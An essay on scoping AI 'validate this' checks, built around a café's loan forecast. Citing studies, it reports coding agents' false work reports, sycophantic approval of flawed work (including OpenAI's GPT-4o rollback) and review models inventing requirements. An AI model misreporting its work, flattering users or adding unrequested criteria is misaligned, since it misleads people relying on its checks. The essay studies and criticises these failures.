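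The assistant may read too much into what it finds. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that reviewed each question before asking it and dropped those it could answer itself. In a shopping task, the agent sometimes mistook the options listed on a product page for the customer's preferences, so it failed to ask about things it needed to know. In the café's file, the loan row might be left over from a template the owner downloaded, or it might record a loan the café already has.

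The assistant can ask a better question by reading the file first. For example, it might ask, "I see loan repayments starting in month three. Is this going to the lender, and have they given you a template?" This shows the owner that the assistant has read the file, and lets them easily correct a wrong inference.

### When the user is away

The owner may give an agent a long job, such as checking the forecast, correcting it and drafting the loan application overnight. An agent that asks a question at two in the morning waits hours for an answer, so the rule will usually favour guessing. But a wrong guess also wastes more work, because the agent builds everything else on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report for calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal ones.

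They measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave agents tasks with one piece of information missing, supplied it at a fixed point in the work, and recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require software tools:

| When the information arrived | Success when the goal was missing | Success when a data source was missing |
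|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that had known it all along. By 70% of the way through the task, learning the goal no longer helped. The benefit of learning about missing data sources declined more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of what they needed by exploring.

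The pattern was much weaker on the other two sets of tasks. On code repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. On office tasks, when agents learned the goal made no reliable difference. Late answers still led to more wasted work on all three sets of tasks.

For an overnight job, the assistant should read the file and ask about the lender before the owner logs off, even if it is fairly confident. If the owner has already gone, it can correct the totals, which any purpose would require, and put off drafting the application. Extending the forecast to 24 months would mean rewriting most of a finished application.

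## The case for stating exactly what was and was not checked

The café owner gets a verdict whether the assistant asks what they want or guesses. The sums can be valid even if the loan application isn't, so the owner can't use a verdict of "valid" without knowing which the assistant meant.

Asking a question first doesn't tell the owner what the assistant checked. Suppose the assistant asks whether the forecast is for a lender, the owner says yes, and the assistant replies, "It looks good." The owner still doesn't know whether the assistant compared the sales with the number of seats or only added up the columns. The assistant usually has to guess or ask before it has any criteria, but either way it should tell the owner which criteria it used.

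### What "looks good" suggests

Speakers often convey more than their words mean. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice called this extra meaning an "implicature" and explained how listeners work it out. Listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating, which normally involves following four kinds of maxim. Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs, and no more. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

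In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver can infer that it may well be, because the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut.

The café owner can reason about "It looks good" in the same way. The owner asked whether the forecast was valid, so the reply is relevant only if the assistant looked at things that affect the answer. A cooperative speaker wouldn't say it without evidence, and would mention anything important they had skipped. The owner therefore concludes that the assistant checked everything that matters and found no serious fault, but it may only have recalculated some totals.

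As Grice pointed out, a speaker can say something true while implying something false. If a user asks an assistant to check a whole forecast and it checks only the totals, the reply "I found one error in the totals and fixed it" can be true and still mislead the user into thinking the assistant checked the rest.

Sometimes a speaker can't satisfy two maxims at once. Grice imagines someone planning a trip who asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the traveller needs, but a more precise one would have been a guess, so the traveller infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. An assistant that hasn't seen the bank's rules has a similar problem. It has no evidence that the forecast meets them, but if it doesn't mention the rules, the owner may assume the forecast meets them.

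The assistant can solve this by adding a few words. Grice observed that a speaker can explicitly cancel an implicature. In "The sums are right, but I haven't seen the bank's rules," the second clause keeps the owner from inferring that the work also meets those rules. Much of a scope statement consists of cancellations like this one.

Grice also compared information to money, because people often give it without knowing how the recipient will use it. He thought the presumption should be that speakers include a detail if it would let the listener answer many further questions. The criteria for a check are such a detail. An owner who reads "I checked this as a plan for your own use" can tell that the verdict doesn't settle what a bank would think, even if the assistant never thought of a bank.

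### How accountants report a check

Lenders and regulators act on accountants' reports, so the profession has detailed rules about what a report may imply. Many come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers "assurance engagements" other than audits and reviews of past accounts. In these engagements, an accountant checks something, such as a company's sustainability report, so that other people can have more confidence in it.

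Before accepting such a job, the accountant has to establish that there are suitable criteria, because the IAASB says a conclusion without them is open to "individual interpretation and misunderstanding". For example, a company could measure customer satisfaction by counting resolved complaints or repeat purchases, and the two could give different answers. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify, so "validate this" would not be enough.

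If the criteria are unsuitable, the accountant has to discuss the problem with the client and, if they can't fix it, normally can't accept the job as an assurance engagement. The accountant may instead check only the part that has suitable criteria, and may then need to make clear that the report doesn't cover the whole. But the IAASB accepts that readers know some criteria through "general understanding", and gives the example of measuring time in hours and minutes. Readers presumably also know that a total should include all its rows, which supports applying the usual checks without explaining each one.

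The wording of the conclusion depends on how much work the accountant has done. After a thorough check, which gives "reasonable assurance", the accountant states an opinion, for example that a company has complied with a law. After a lighter check, which gives "limited assurance", the accountant says only that they found nothing to suggest that it has not.

An accountant's statement that "nothing has come to our attention" means little until the reader knows how thoroughly the accountant looked. The IAASB therefore expects accountants to describe their work in more detail in a limited-assurance report than they normally do in a reasonable-assurance report. They must state that the limited-assurance report provides substantially less assurance, and they may also name procedures that a fuller check would have included.

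Accountants can also report without giving any conclusion. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers "agreed-upon procedures", where the client and the accountant agree in advance what the accountant will do. For example, the accountant might check the bidding records for every contract worth over $25,000 to see whether at least three approved contractors bid. The accountant reports the findings, and readers draw their own conclusions. Both standards remain current, and the IAASB (2026) has issued narrow amendments to them on the use of outside experts, effective from 15 December 2026.

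| Kind of job | Who chooses the procedures | What the accountant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The accountant | An opinion that the work meets the criteria |
| Limited assurance | The accountant, who does less | Whether anything suggested that it doesn't |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The client and the accountant together | The facts found, with no opinion |

The IAASB advises accountants on which verbs to use for agreed-upon procedures. "Recalculate" and "compare" can be acceptable because they describe what the accountant did. "We verify" and "we certify" may mislead by implying an opinion, and "test" and "examine" are too vague without further detail. "Validated" is also too vague on its own and may also imply an opinion.

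The IAASB's *ISAE 3400, The Examination of Prospective Financial Information* (2018) is the closest match to the café's case because it covers forecasts, including cash-flow forecasts for lenders. The accountant reports three things separately: whether anything suggests that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, an opinion on whether the forecast follows properly from them, and a warning that actual results will probably differ. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, also treats a forecast's assumptions as a separate element on which an accountant may give limited assurance.

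The guidance in ISAE 3400 would also help with two of the café's faults. If a forecast assumes that sales will outgrow a factory's capacity, the IAASB wants it to include the cost of adding capacity or of meeting the demand another way. A café's seats limit its sales in a similar way. The guidance also says that the right length for a forecast can depend on its readers, and gives the example of a loan application, where the forecast covers the time needed to generate the repayments. An accountant should decline or withdraw from a job if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. An AI assistant shouldn't go that far, because telling the owner that 8% a month is unrealistic is most of the help it can give.

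### How much of this suits a chat

Accountants settle the criteria before they start, so their example supports asking for criteria at least as much as reporting what was checked. But restarting a formal engagement with different criteria would be expensive, while an assistant can often repeat a check in minutes. In a chat, a clear statement afterwards of what was and was not checked can therefore partly replace a written agreement beforehand.

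An assurance report also needs a reader other than the person responsible for the work. The café owner may be the only reader of the assistant's reply, but the IAASB lets an accountant apply the same principles in that situation if the report restricts its use to the person responsible. An assistant can similarly say who the check was for. Otherwise, if the owner later forwards the reply to the bank, the bank may read "It looks good" as a judgment on the loan.

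Accountants are subject to ethical rules and quality controls that a chatbot is not, so an assistant shouldn't use their terms to sound authoritative. The IAASB asks even accountants to avoid misusing words such as "audit" and "review" in reports that aren't assurance reports, and to avoid any statement that readers could mistake for a conclusion based on sufficient evidence. An assistant that glances at the formulas and says "looks good" without qualification is making that kind of statement.

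Many checks in a chat are too small to need a statement of what was and wasn't checked. If someone drafting a letter asks whether "practise" is right in the second line, "Yes, it's a verb there" is a complete answer. The IAASB similarly exempts some opinions that are incidental to a larger job, under several conditions. It is stricter about formal conclusions, which an accountant may give aloud or as a symbol only if a written report is also readily available. By that standard, an assistant could show a green tick beside the forecast if the tick linked to an explanation.

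The agreed-upon procedures report is a poor model for the café because it leaves the conclusion to the reader. That suits a regulator who helped choose the procedures and knows what the results mean. The café's owner wanted a judgment from the assistant, and a list of recalculated cells would help them little. The ISAE 3400 format suits the owner better because it gives separate conclusions on the assumptions and the arithmetic.

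### What a scope statement should contain

A good scope statement identifies the work and gives the criteria, method and coverage. It appears beside the findings and ends with what the assistant left unchecked.

| Part | What it tells the owner | In the café's case |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which file the verdict applies to | The 12-month forecast uploaded today |
| Criteria | What "valid" meant | Correct sums, and sales a lender could believe |
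| Method | How the assistant tested each criterion | Recalculation, and a comparison of sales with seats |
| Coverage | How much of the work it examined | Every total and balance |
| Findings | What it found | One short total, and growth that is too high |
| Unchecked | What the verdict doesn't cover | The lender's rules, and the owner's past sales |

People tend to forget to say which version they checked. If the owner corrects the total and also changes the rent after the check, the verdict doesn't cover the new file. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to AI systems that write software. It counts a claim in a report as faithful only if the records support its scope, its conditions and the state of the work it describes. A test that passed before the last edit may not show whether the current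 program works.

A list of everything the assistant did not check could be endless. The IAASB concedes that an accountant who does a lighter check may be unable to name everything a fuller one would include. Grice's argument suggests that the assistant should list an item only if the owner would probably assume it had been checked and a fault there would matter. The assistant would therefore list the bank's rules, but not whether another business has registered the café's name.

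For the café, the whole reply could be this short:

> I checked the 12-month forecast you uploaded today. I assumed it's for a lender because it includes loan repayments, but you can correct me if it's for something else. It isn't ready to send. Sales grow 8% a month, and if you now fill 60% of your seats (my guess), the café would be full in the seventh month. June's total outgoings leave out insurance, so the closing balances are too high from June onwards. I recalculated every total and balance and found no other mistakes in the sums. I haven't compared the figures with your past sales, and I haven't seen the lender's rules. You could ask how many months they want, because some lenders want more than 12.

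A bad one can sound more thorough:

> I thoroughly checked your forecast's formulas, assumptions and overall structure. I found and fixed one error in the totals, and everything now looks good. I can make mistakes, so I recommend consulting a qualified professional before making financial decisions.

In the bad version, the assistant mentions the assumptions without saying how it tested them or what it compared them with. The owner can't tell whether the assistant had a lender in mind, and has no reason to ask about the length. The assistant warns at the end that something might be wrong but doesn't help the owner find it. It also changed a cell in the file without saying which one.

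The good version puts the assumed purpose first and the verdict next, so an owner who stops reading after two paragraphs will still know that the forecast isn't ready and why. Stating the assumed purpose also helps the owner notice gaps the assistant didn't think of. For example, an owner who is selling half the business to a friend will see at once that the assistant checked the forecast for the wrong reader, even though the list of unchecked items doesn't mention the friend.

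### When a scope statement can replace a question

Under the rule for asking, an assistant compares the expected loss from a wrong guess with the time a question takes. When a wrong guess wasted 30 minutes and a question took 5, an assistant that was 90% sure did better by proceeding than by asking.

But if nobody notices a wrong guess until the bank replies, the owner might lose 300 minutes. With a 10% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss is 0.1 × 300 = 30 minutes, six times the time lost by asking. The assistant would need to be over 98% sure of the purpose before guessing was better than asking.

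If the assistant writes, "I checked this as a plan for hiring a barista," the owner can correct a wrong guess straight away. The loss from a wrong guess returns to 30 minutes, the expected loss falls to 3 minutes, and proceeding is again the better choice. The assistant then needs to be only about 83% confident to proceed.

This assumes that the owner reads the statement and notices the mismatch. If d is the chance that they do, the expected loss at 90% confidence is

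0.1 × [30d + 300(1 − d)] = 30 − 27d minutes

If the owner notices the stated assumption half the time, the expected loss from proceeding is 16.5 minutes, so the assistant should still ask. Proceeding beats a five-minute question only if the owner notices more than about 93% of the time. That is hard to achieve, even before allowing for the chance that the statement is untrue. The owner is more likely to notice an assumption in the first line than one at the bottom of a long report.

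A scope statement also can't replace a question when the assistant is less sure. At 70% confidence, the expected loss from guessing is 9 minutes even if the owner always notices a wrong guess, so a five-minute question is still better. Nor does the statement help if it comes after the assistant has acted on the guess, as when an agent sends the application to the bank overnight and explains its assumptions in the morning.

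### Boilerplate and shallow checks

One objection is that scope statements will turn into boilerplate that people learn to skip. Accountants' reports show how this can happen. The IAASB lists 18 elements for an agreed-upon procedures report, including a statement that further procedures might have brought other matters to light. That is true of almost every check, so readers learn nothing from it about the particular check being reported.

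Extra detail can also mislead. Grice noted that listeners may look for a special point in unneeded information. If someone asks whether a thing is true and is told that it certainly is, along with all the evidence, they may start to doubt it. An assistant that lists nine successful checks on a simple sum could raise the same kind of doubt.

The AI can fix this by leaving out any sentence that would fit equally well under another person's forecast. It would cut "I can make mistakes" but keep "I haven't seen the lender's rules." In ISAE 3000, the IAASB similarly asks accountants to fit the report to the job and to summarise their work without overstating it or making it ambiguous. For a small check, the verdict can include its own scope. "The sums are right" includes the criterion and is only one word longer than "It looks good."

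This doesn't fully answer the objection. A bookkeeper who has twenty similar forecasts checked each week will see nearly the same list each time, however carefully the assistant words it, and will probably stop reading it.

The other objection is that scope statements excuse shallow checks. An assistant could recalculate the totals, report honestly that it did nothing else, and leave the owner to find the growth rate. Accountants face the same temptation, and several IAASB rules guard against it. A limited check must still give readers meaningful confidence. An accountant who can't find enough evidence for a thorough check may not relabel it as a limited one. If something looks wrong during a limited check, the accountant has to investigate further.

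The IAASB also doesn't treat a missing procedure as a limitation if the accountant can get enough evidence another way. An assistant without the café's sales records can still compare the forecast with the number of seats, so it shouldn't list the growth rate as unchecked. It should list only what it had no reasonable way to check, and say what it would need. For example, it should list the bank's rules, which it doesn't have, but not a balance it could have recalculated in a second.

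Nobody inspects an assistant's replies the way a regulator might inspect an accountant's files, so these rules depend on the assistant following them. Still, a shallow check is easier to spot when the assistant states what it checked. If it writes "I only recalculated the totals", the owner can ask for more, which they would have no reason to do after reading "It looks good".

Stating what was not checked works only if the owner understands why the totals aren't enough, and many owners won't. The assistant should therefore explain what each gap means for the owner's decision. "I haven't checked whether the café could really sell this much, so I wouldn't borrow on these figures yet" is much harder to misread than "I did not assess the revenue assumptions," which is accurate but easy to ignore.

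## Can a model tell which criteria the user had in mind?

People who favour running the usual checks without asking assume that an assistant can infer most of the criteria from the file, which people who would rather ask first doubt. In the rule for when to ask, p was the chance that the assistant's best guess about the purpose is right, and the values of 70% and 90% were only examples. If p is usually above 90%, most questions waste the user's time. If it is closer to 50%, an assistant that starts without asking will often check carefully against the wrong standard.

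The evidence on p comes from related tasks. Some researchers removed requirements from an instruction and recorded whether models met them anyway. Others gave models a written requirement and counted how often the models faulted work that met it.

### Meeting requirements nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the instructions that developers write for products built on a language model. Instructions for a travel adviser, for example, might set the tone and forbid bookings but never mention visas. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, and a model proposed others by imagining or examining poor answers. The researchers then kept each requirement that at least one of three reviewers thought important.

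Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements and omitted the rest, with the selection rotated so that every requirement was stated as often as it was omitted. For each requirement, a short program or another model then checked whether the answers met it. The checking models agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time on average.

In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. A travel adviser that mentions visas in nine out of ten relevant answers would fall below that threshold, so the average answer met more than 41.1% of the unstated requirements. Leaving a requirement unstated still lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.

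Models did best with requirements that apply to almost any answer. They reached the threshold for 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. The café's short total breaks a universal requirement, and its missing 12 months break a conditional one.

The guesses were also unstable. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 models. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Changing the rest of the prompt also made results vary more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An owner whose assistant caught an unrealistic growth rate last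 year can't be sure that a newer model will catch one.

Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many of them. They followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged 85.0% when it had 19 to follow at once. This is another reason to check each criterion in its own pass, even when the user could list them all.

The models in these tests are several generations old, and current ones probably guess better and handle longer lists. The requirements also describe how to write an answer, which is a different task from checking someone else's spreadsheet. The split between universal and conditional requirements seems more likely to apply to checking than the 41.1% figure does.

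### What researchers leave out of their questions

A deep research agent is an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked three junior researchers to use one of these agents for two weeks on questions from their own work. When an answer disappointed them, the researchers reworded the question and tried again.

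In 176 of 203 pairs, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% left out the scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% left out preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison or the form of the answer. Some left out more than one of these. The collection includes only questions that had gone wrong, so these figures show what people turned out to need but not how often people leave things out.

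Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from complete questions in three collections and ran three agents on both versions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch use fairly small models trained for research. The third agent was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, with DR Tulu's search tools. Another model scored every answer by how well it served the complete question. These are the average scores, out of 1, on a collection called DeepResearch Bench:

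| Agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Technical terms made vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Losing all three kinds of information lowered the score by 40–45% on this collection and by 60–65% on a second. Losing only the preferences usually lowered the score less than losing the scope did, but the difference was often too small to distinguish from chance.

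This may not mean that an assistant can manage without evaluation criteria, even though they count as preferences. The researchers removed criteria together with format, depth and audience, so a lost request for a table counted the same as a lost standard. A research question is also still specific without its criteria, whereas "validate this" gives an assistant little else to go on. The café's missing facts don't even belong to one category. "This is for a lender" describes an audience, which is a preference, but the bank's 24 months is a period, which is part of the scope.

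In one example, the complete question asked about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to control bleeding after tonsil removal. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Yet across the experiment, removing information caused no significant fall in the share of citations that supported their claims. An owner who checked only the sources would not have noticed that the answer addressed a different question.

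Some omissions did no harm. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema left a perfect score unchanged, because the answer covered severe cases anyway. The café's short total is similar, because it needs correcting no matter who reads the forecast.

When scope was missing, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the user's question, and more had no source in the question, the earlier searches or the retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents fell back on what they had learned in training. More searching may not fix the problem. For *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), researchers collected 653 real questions about images from Korean online communities and rewrote each one to make it explicit. The rewriting alone raised scores by 8 to 22 percentage points across 39 models. Models with web search still did worse on the original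 questions than models without it did on the explicit ones.

### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

Wen and colleagues also sorted the agents' answers by whether the agent asked the user about the missing information, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing. Most runs fell into the last group. On the second collection, with all three kinds of information removed, 93% of Tongyi's answers, 87% of DR Tulu's and 74% of GPT-5.4's were in this group. GPT-5.4 asked a question in 13% to 18% of runs with all three kinds removed, depending on the collection, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer.

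In three of the four conditions, runs where the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs where the agent noticed nothing. This may not count against scope statements, which depend on stating assumptions, because the agents weren't assigned to one behaviour or the other and may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was hard to miss. Similarly, patients who get brain scans fare worse than patients who don't, because doctors order scans when they already suspect a serious problem.

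Wen and colleagues offer much the same explanation. An agent may overlook an omission that is mild enough for it to reach a sensible reading anyway, and notice one that leaves the user's meaning in real doubt. In one case, a question about how a named species of fungus forms nets to trap its prey became a question about "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote that it would cover "two closely related, evidence-rich systems", and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The agent had good reason to state an assumption, because the question no longer identified the species.

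The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, because no user was there to correct a wrong one. The result is a reason not to assume that writing down a guess improves it. To learn whether stating assumptions helps or harms an answer, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same questions twice, telling it to state its assumptions only once.

### Inventing criteria

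An assistant can also apply a standard nobody wanted, such as marking down a cash-flow forecast for leaving out depreciation. Jin and Chen (2026) looked for this in code in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a written requirement, a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. With the first prompt, they requested only a yes or no. With the second, they also requested an explanation, and with the third, they added a request for a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

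The fuller prompts made several models stricter. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o with the shortest prompt rejected 43 correct programs and passed 4 faulty ones. With the fullest prompt, it passed no faulty programs but rejected 120 correct ones, 77 more than with the shortest.

Not every model showed that trade-off. On the same tasks, asking Mistral Small for an explanation reduced its false rejections from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised its false acceptances from 6.7% to 14.6%. On another set, the fullest prompt increased both kinds of error for a small Llama model. Asking a checker for more reasons can change how strict it is without making it better at telling good work from bad.

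Jin and Chen then sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 589 of them (14.1%), which they labeled "Added Requirement", the model faulted the program for breaking a rule that wasn't in the written requirement. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example of an input that would fail. Invented criteria were therefore a regular cause of false rejection, but the models more often misjudged whether the program met the written requirement.

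### Were the rejections wrong?

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and also checked the programs. In the largest set of tasks in the original release, the code for running the tests never called them, so any program that loaded would pass. Farrag ran each program against stronger tests where they existed and kept 424 correct and 612 faulty programs in Python and Java.

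| Programs counted as correct | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Those that passed the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After further checks against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| The same, but also counting programs that fail only at numeric limits | 5.0% | 8.7% |

On the audited programs, the rise for the same model and program was 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). The models passed only about 1% of faulty programs under either prompt, so extra strictness could prevent few false acceptances. When Farrag copied the original scoring, flaws included, the fullest prompt produced 20.3% false rejections, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study. The models, settings and access routes changed between the two studies, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better models. Within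 the replication, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs with the fullest prompt, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and weaker model from the same company, rejected 18.6%.

The table has a second row because many of the "false" rejections were right. Farrag examined all 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected under the fullest prompt. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and only 23 had no defect that Farrag could find. Later checks raised the number of defective programs to 79. In 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. A reader who checked those reviews against the official labels would have concluded that the models had invented the problems.

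The third row shows how hard it is to set criteria at all. For 29 programs, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the program to store. Such a program may be good enough for numbering the tables in a café but unfit for a bank. Counting those 29 as correct raises the false-rejection rate under the fullest prompt from 5.9% to 8.7%, even though no verdict changes.

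Even a low rate of false alarms can fill a report with them when most of the work is sound. Farrag estimates that if 10 programs in 100 are faulty, the fullest prompt would reject about 15, and roughly a third of those would be correct. But a rejection also gives the developer a specific complaint to check. When models rejected a faulty program, their proposed fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time.

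Both studies apply only indirectly to a request like the café owner's, because both gave the model a written requirement, and adding to it was usually a mistake. An assistant told only to "validate this" has to supply its own criteria before it can check anything. The studies show that models sometimes add criteria they don't need, but they don't show how well models choose criteria when given none.

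Even written criteria may not settle the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, that give no rule for what to do when the criteria conflict. A model then has to decide how to weigh them, and it may agree with a human judge even though the rubric supports neither answer. If the café's forecast has optimistic sales but a large cash reserve, it could fail on "believable" and pass on "able to repay", and the owner may never have considered which matters more.

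### Giving the checker a list of known faults

A model can also learn criteria from experience with similar work, without asking the user. Wenhao Yang and colleagues (not the Yang of *What Prompts Don't Say*) tried this with the reports that coding agents write about their own work. They found that 37% of sampled reports contained an unfaithful (false or unsupported) claim, then built FaithDetector to detect such claims.

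FaithDetector compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. To guide these checks, it uses a taxonomy of 11 types of unfaithful claim, based on 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. One type is crediting work to the wrong file or version, and another is treating a small successful test as proof that the whole program works. The baseline used the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and could search the same records, but its only instruction was "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

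| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The 12.64-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from 9.71 to 15.49. FaithDetector found more of the problems and raised a smaller share of false alarms, a better result than simply making a checker stricter would give.

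In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", where more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the saved code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the baseline reported no clear problem. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. An agent wrote that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

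This is encouraging for the usual checks, because the taxonomy came from past failures and needed nothing from the user. But the baseline also had no fixed targets to judge and no set form for its answers, and either of these, rather than the criteria, could account for part of the gap. A checker that has to give evidence and a reason for every claim may work more carefully whatever list it uses, or even without one. The baseline's request was also more specific than the café owner's, since "unfaithful" names the kind of fault to look for.

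### Finding criteria and choosing among them

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether a model can recover criteria it hasn't seen. It uses tasks from due diligence, the investigation a company makes before a purchase or a large contract. The researchers gave a model the instructions for a piece of work and between 5 and 17 documents, and asked it to write the criteria for judging the finished work. They then compared its criteria with a hidden list of 58 to 73 criteria written by senior practitioners.

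When asked once, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered about 78% of the experts' criteria on average, ranging from 66% to 85% depending on the kind of task. But if work has five essential criteria and the model finds each independently with probability 0.78, it finds all five only about 29% of the time (0.78⁵).

Karkehabadi and colleagues raised the average to 87.6% by searching the documents in several ways. One search went through contract provisions, another followed names from document to document, and a third started from stated facts. During development, each search added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers of software requirements found more faults when each used a different procedure.

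The wide search also produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each task, including hundreds that the experts hadn't asked for. That was far too many to show anyone. When the researchers cut each list to 60, about the length of the experts' own, it covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. When they used the experts' list to choose the 60, the selection covered the same 87.6% as the full list, and choosing only 30 this way still covered 81.6%.

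The selection was poor partly because the rule favoured candidates that resembled many others. For the café, that rule might keep five remarks about labels and drop the only one about growth. A rule based on the harm from a missed fault, as in the ranked list of checks for the café, might do better, but the researchers didn't test one. They tried two ways of having a language model prune the list, and both made it worse.

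The test covers only four tasks, and the same model wrote the criteria and judged whether they matched the experts', with no human check. The instructions also gave far more information than "validate this". One was a request for a due diligence memo for a procurement committee, which states both the kind of document and its reader. The 78% is therefore probably too high an estimate for the café owner's request.

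### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would start with files that people want checked, each with the request its owner would naturally type. Before anyone reviews the work, an interviewer would ask the owner what the file is for and what would make it unfit for that purpose, and an expert in the field would add the usual checks. The criteria need to be recorded first because an owner who has just read a persuasive complaint about, say, depreciation might decide that it had mattered all along.

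The researchers would then prepare a sound version of each file and several faulty ones. Some faults would be wrong for any purpose, like the short total. Others would matter only for the owner's purpose or break a rule that isn't in the file. The same model would check every version with the same tools and the same form of answer, and only the request would vary:

| What the model receives | What the comparison shows |
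|---|---|
| The file and the owner's own words | How well the model guesses |
| The same, plus one sentence on the purpose | How much one answered question could help |
| The same, plus the full list of criteria | How well the model checks when it needn't guess |

Before each check in which it is given only the owner's words, the model would also write down what it thinks the work is for. Comparing what it wrote with the interview would give a direct estimate of p, which none of the studies above provides.

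If the model does nearly as well with the owner's words as with the full list, counting both false acceptances and false rejections, it can apply the usual checks and rarely needs to ask. If the sentence about purpose closes most of the gap between the two, one question is probably worth the interruption. If only the full list closes the gap, the model can neither guess the criteria nor get them from a single question, so owners would need to see which criteria it used before relying on a verdict. The researchers should report each kind of fault separately, because a model could find every short total and still never check how many months the bank wants.

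## Does the user want scrutiny or approval?

A person who writes "validate this" about their own work could want it tested, as one validates a spreadsheet, or accepted, as one validates someone's feelings. "Is this right?" is just as ambiguous, because people ask it when they have doubts and also when they have finished and would like to hear that they did well. The café owner may have spent three weekends on the forecast and be hoping for approval. An assistant that assumes this can reply, "This is a solid, well-organised forecast," without mentioning the growth rate.

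That reply is hard to fault because the owner set no standard that "solid" could contradict. If the owner had asked whether sales could grow 8% a month, "yes" would be wrong, and anyone who counted the seats could show it. The lack of a standard also makes the problem hard for researchers to detect, because they usually identify sycophancy by comparing a model's answer with a known correct one.

### How ratings reward approval

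Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score highly more likely. Some of the scores come from people's ratings, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a persuasive reply that agrees with them to a correct one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off,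 but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

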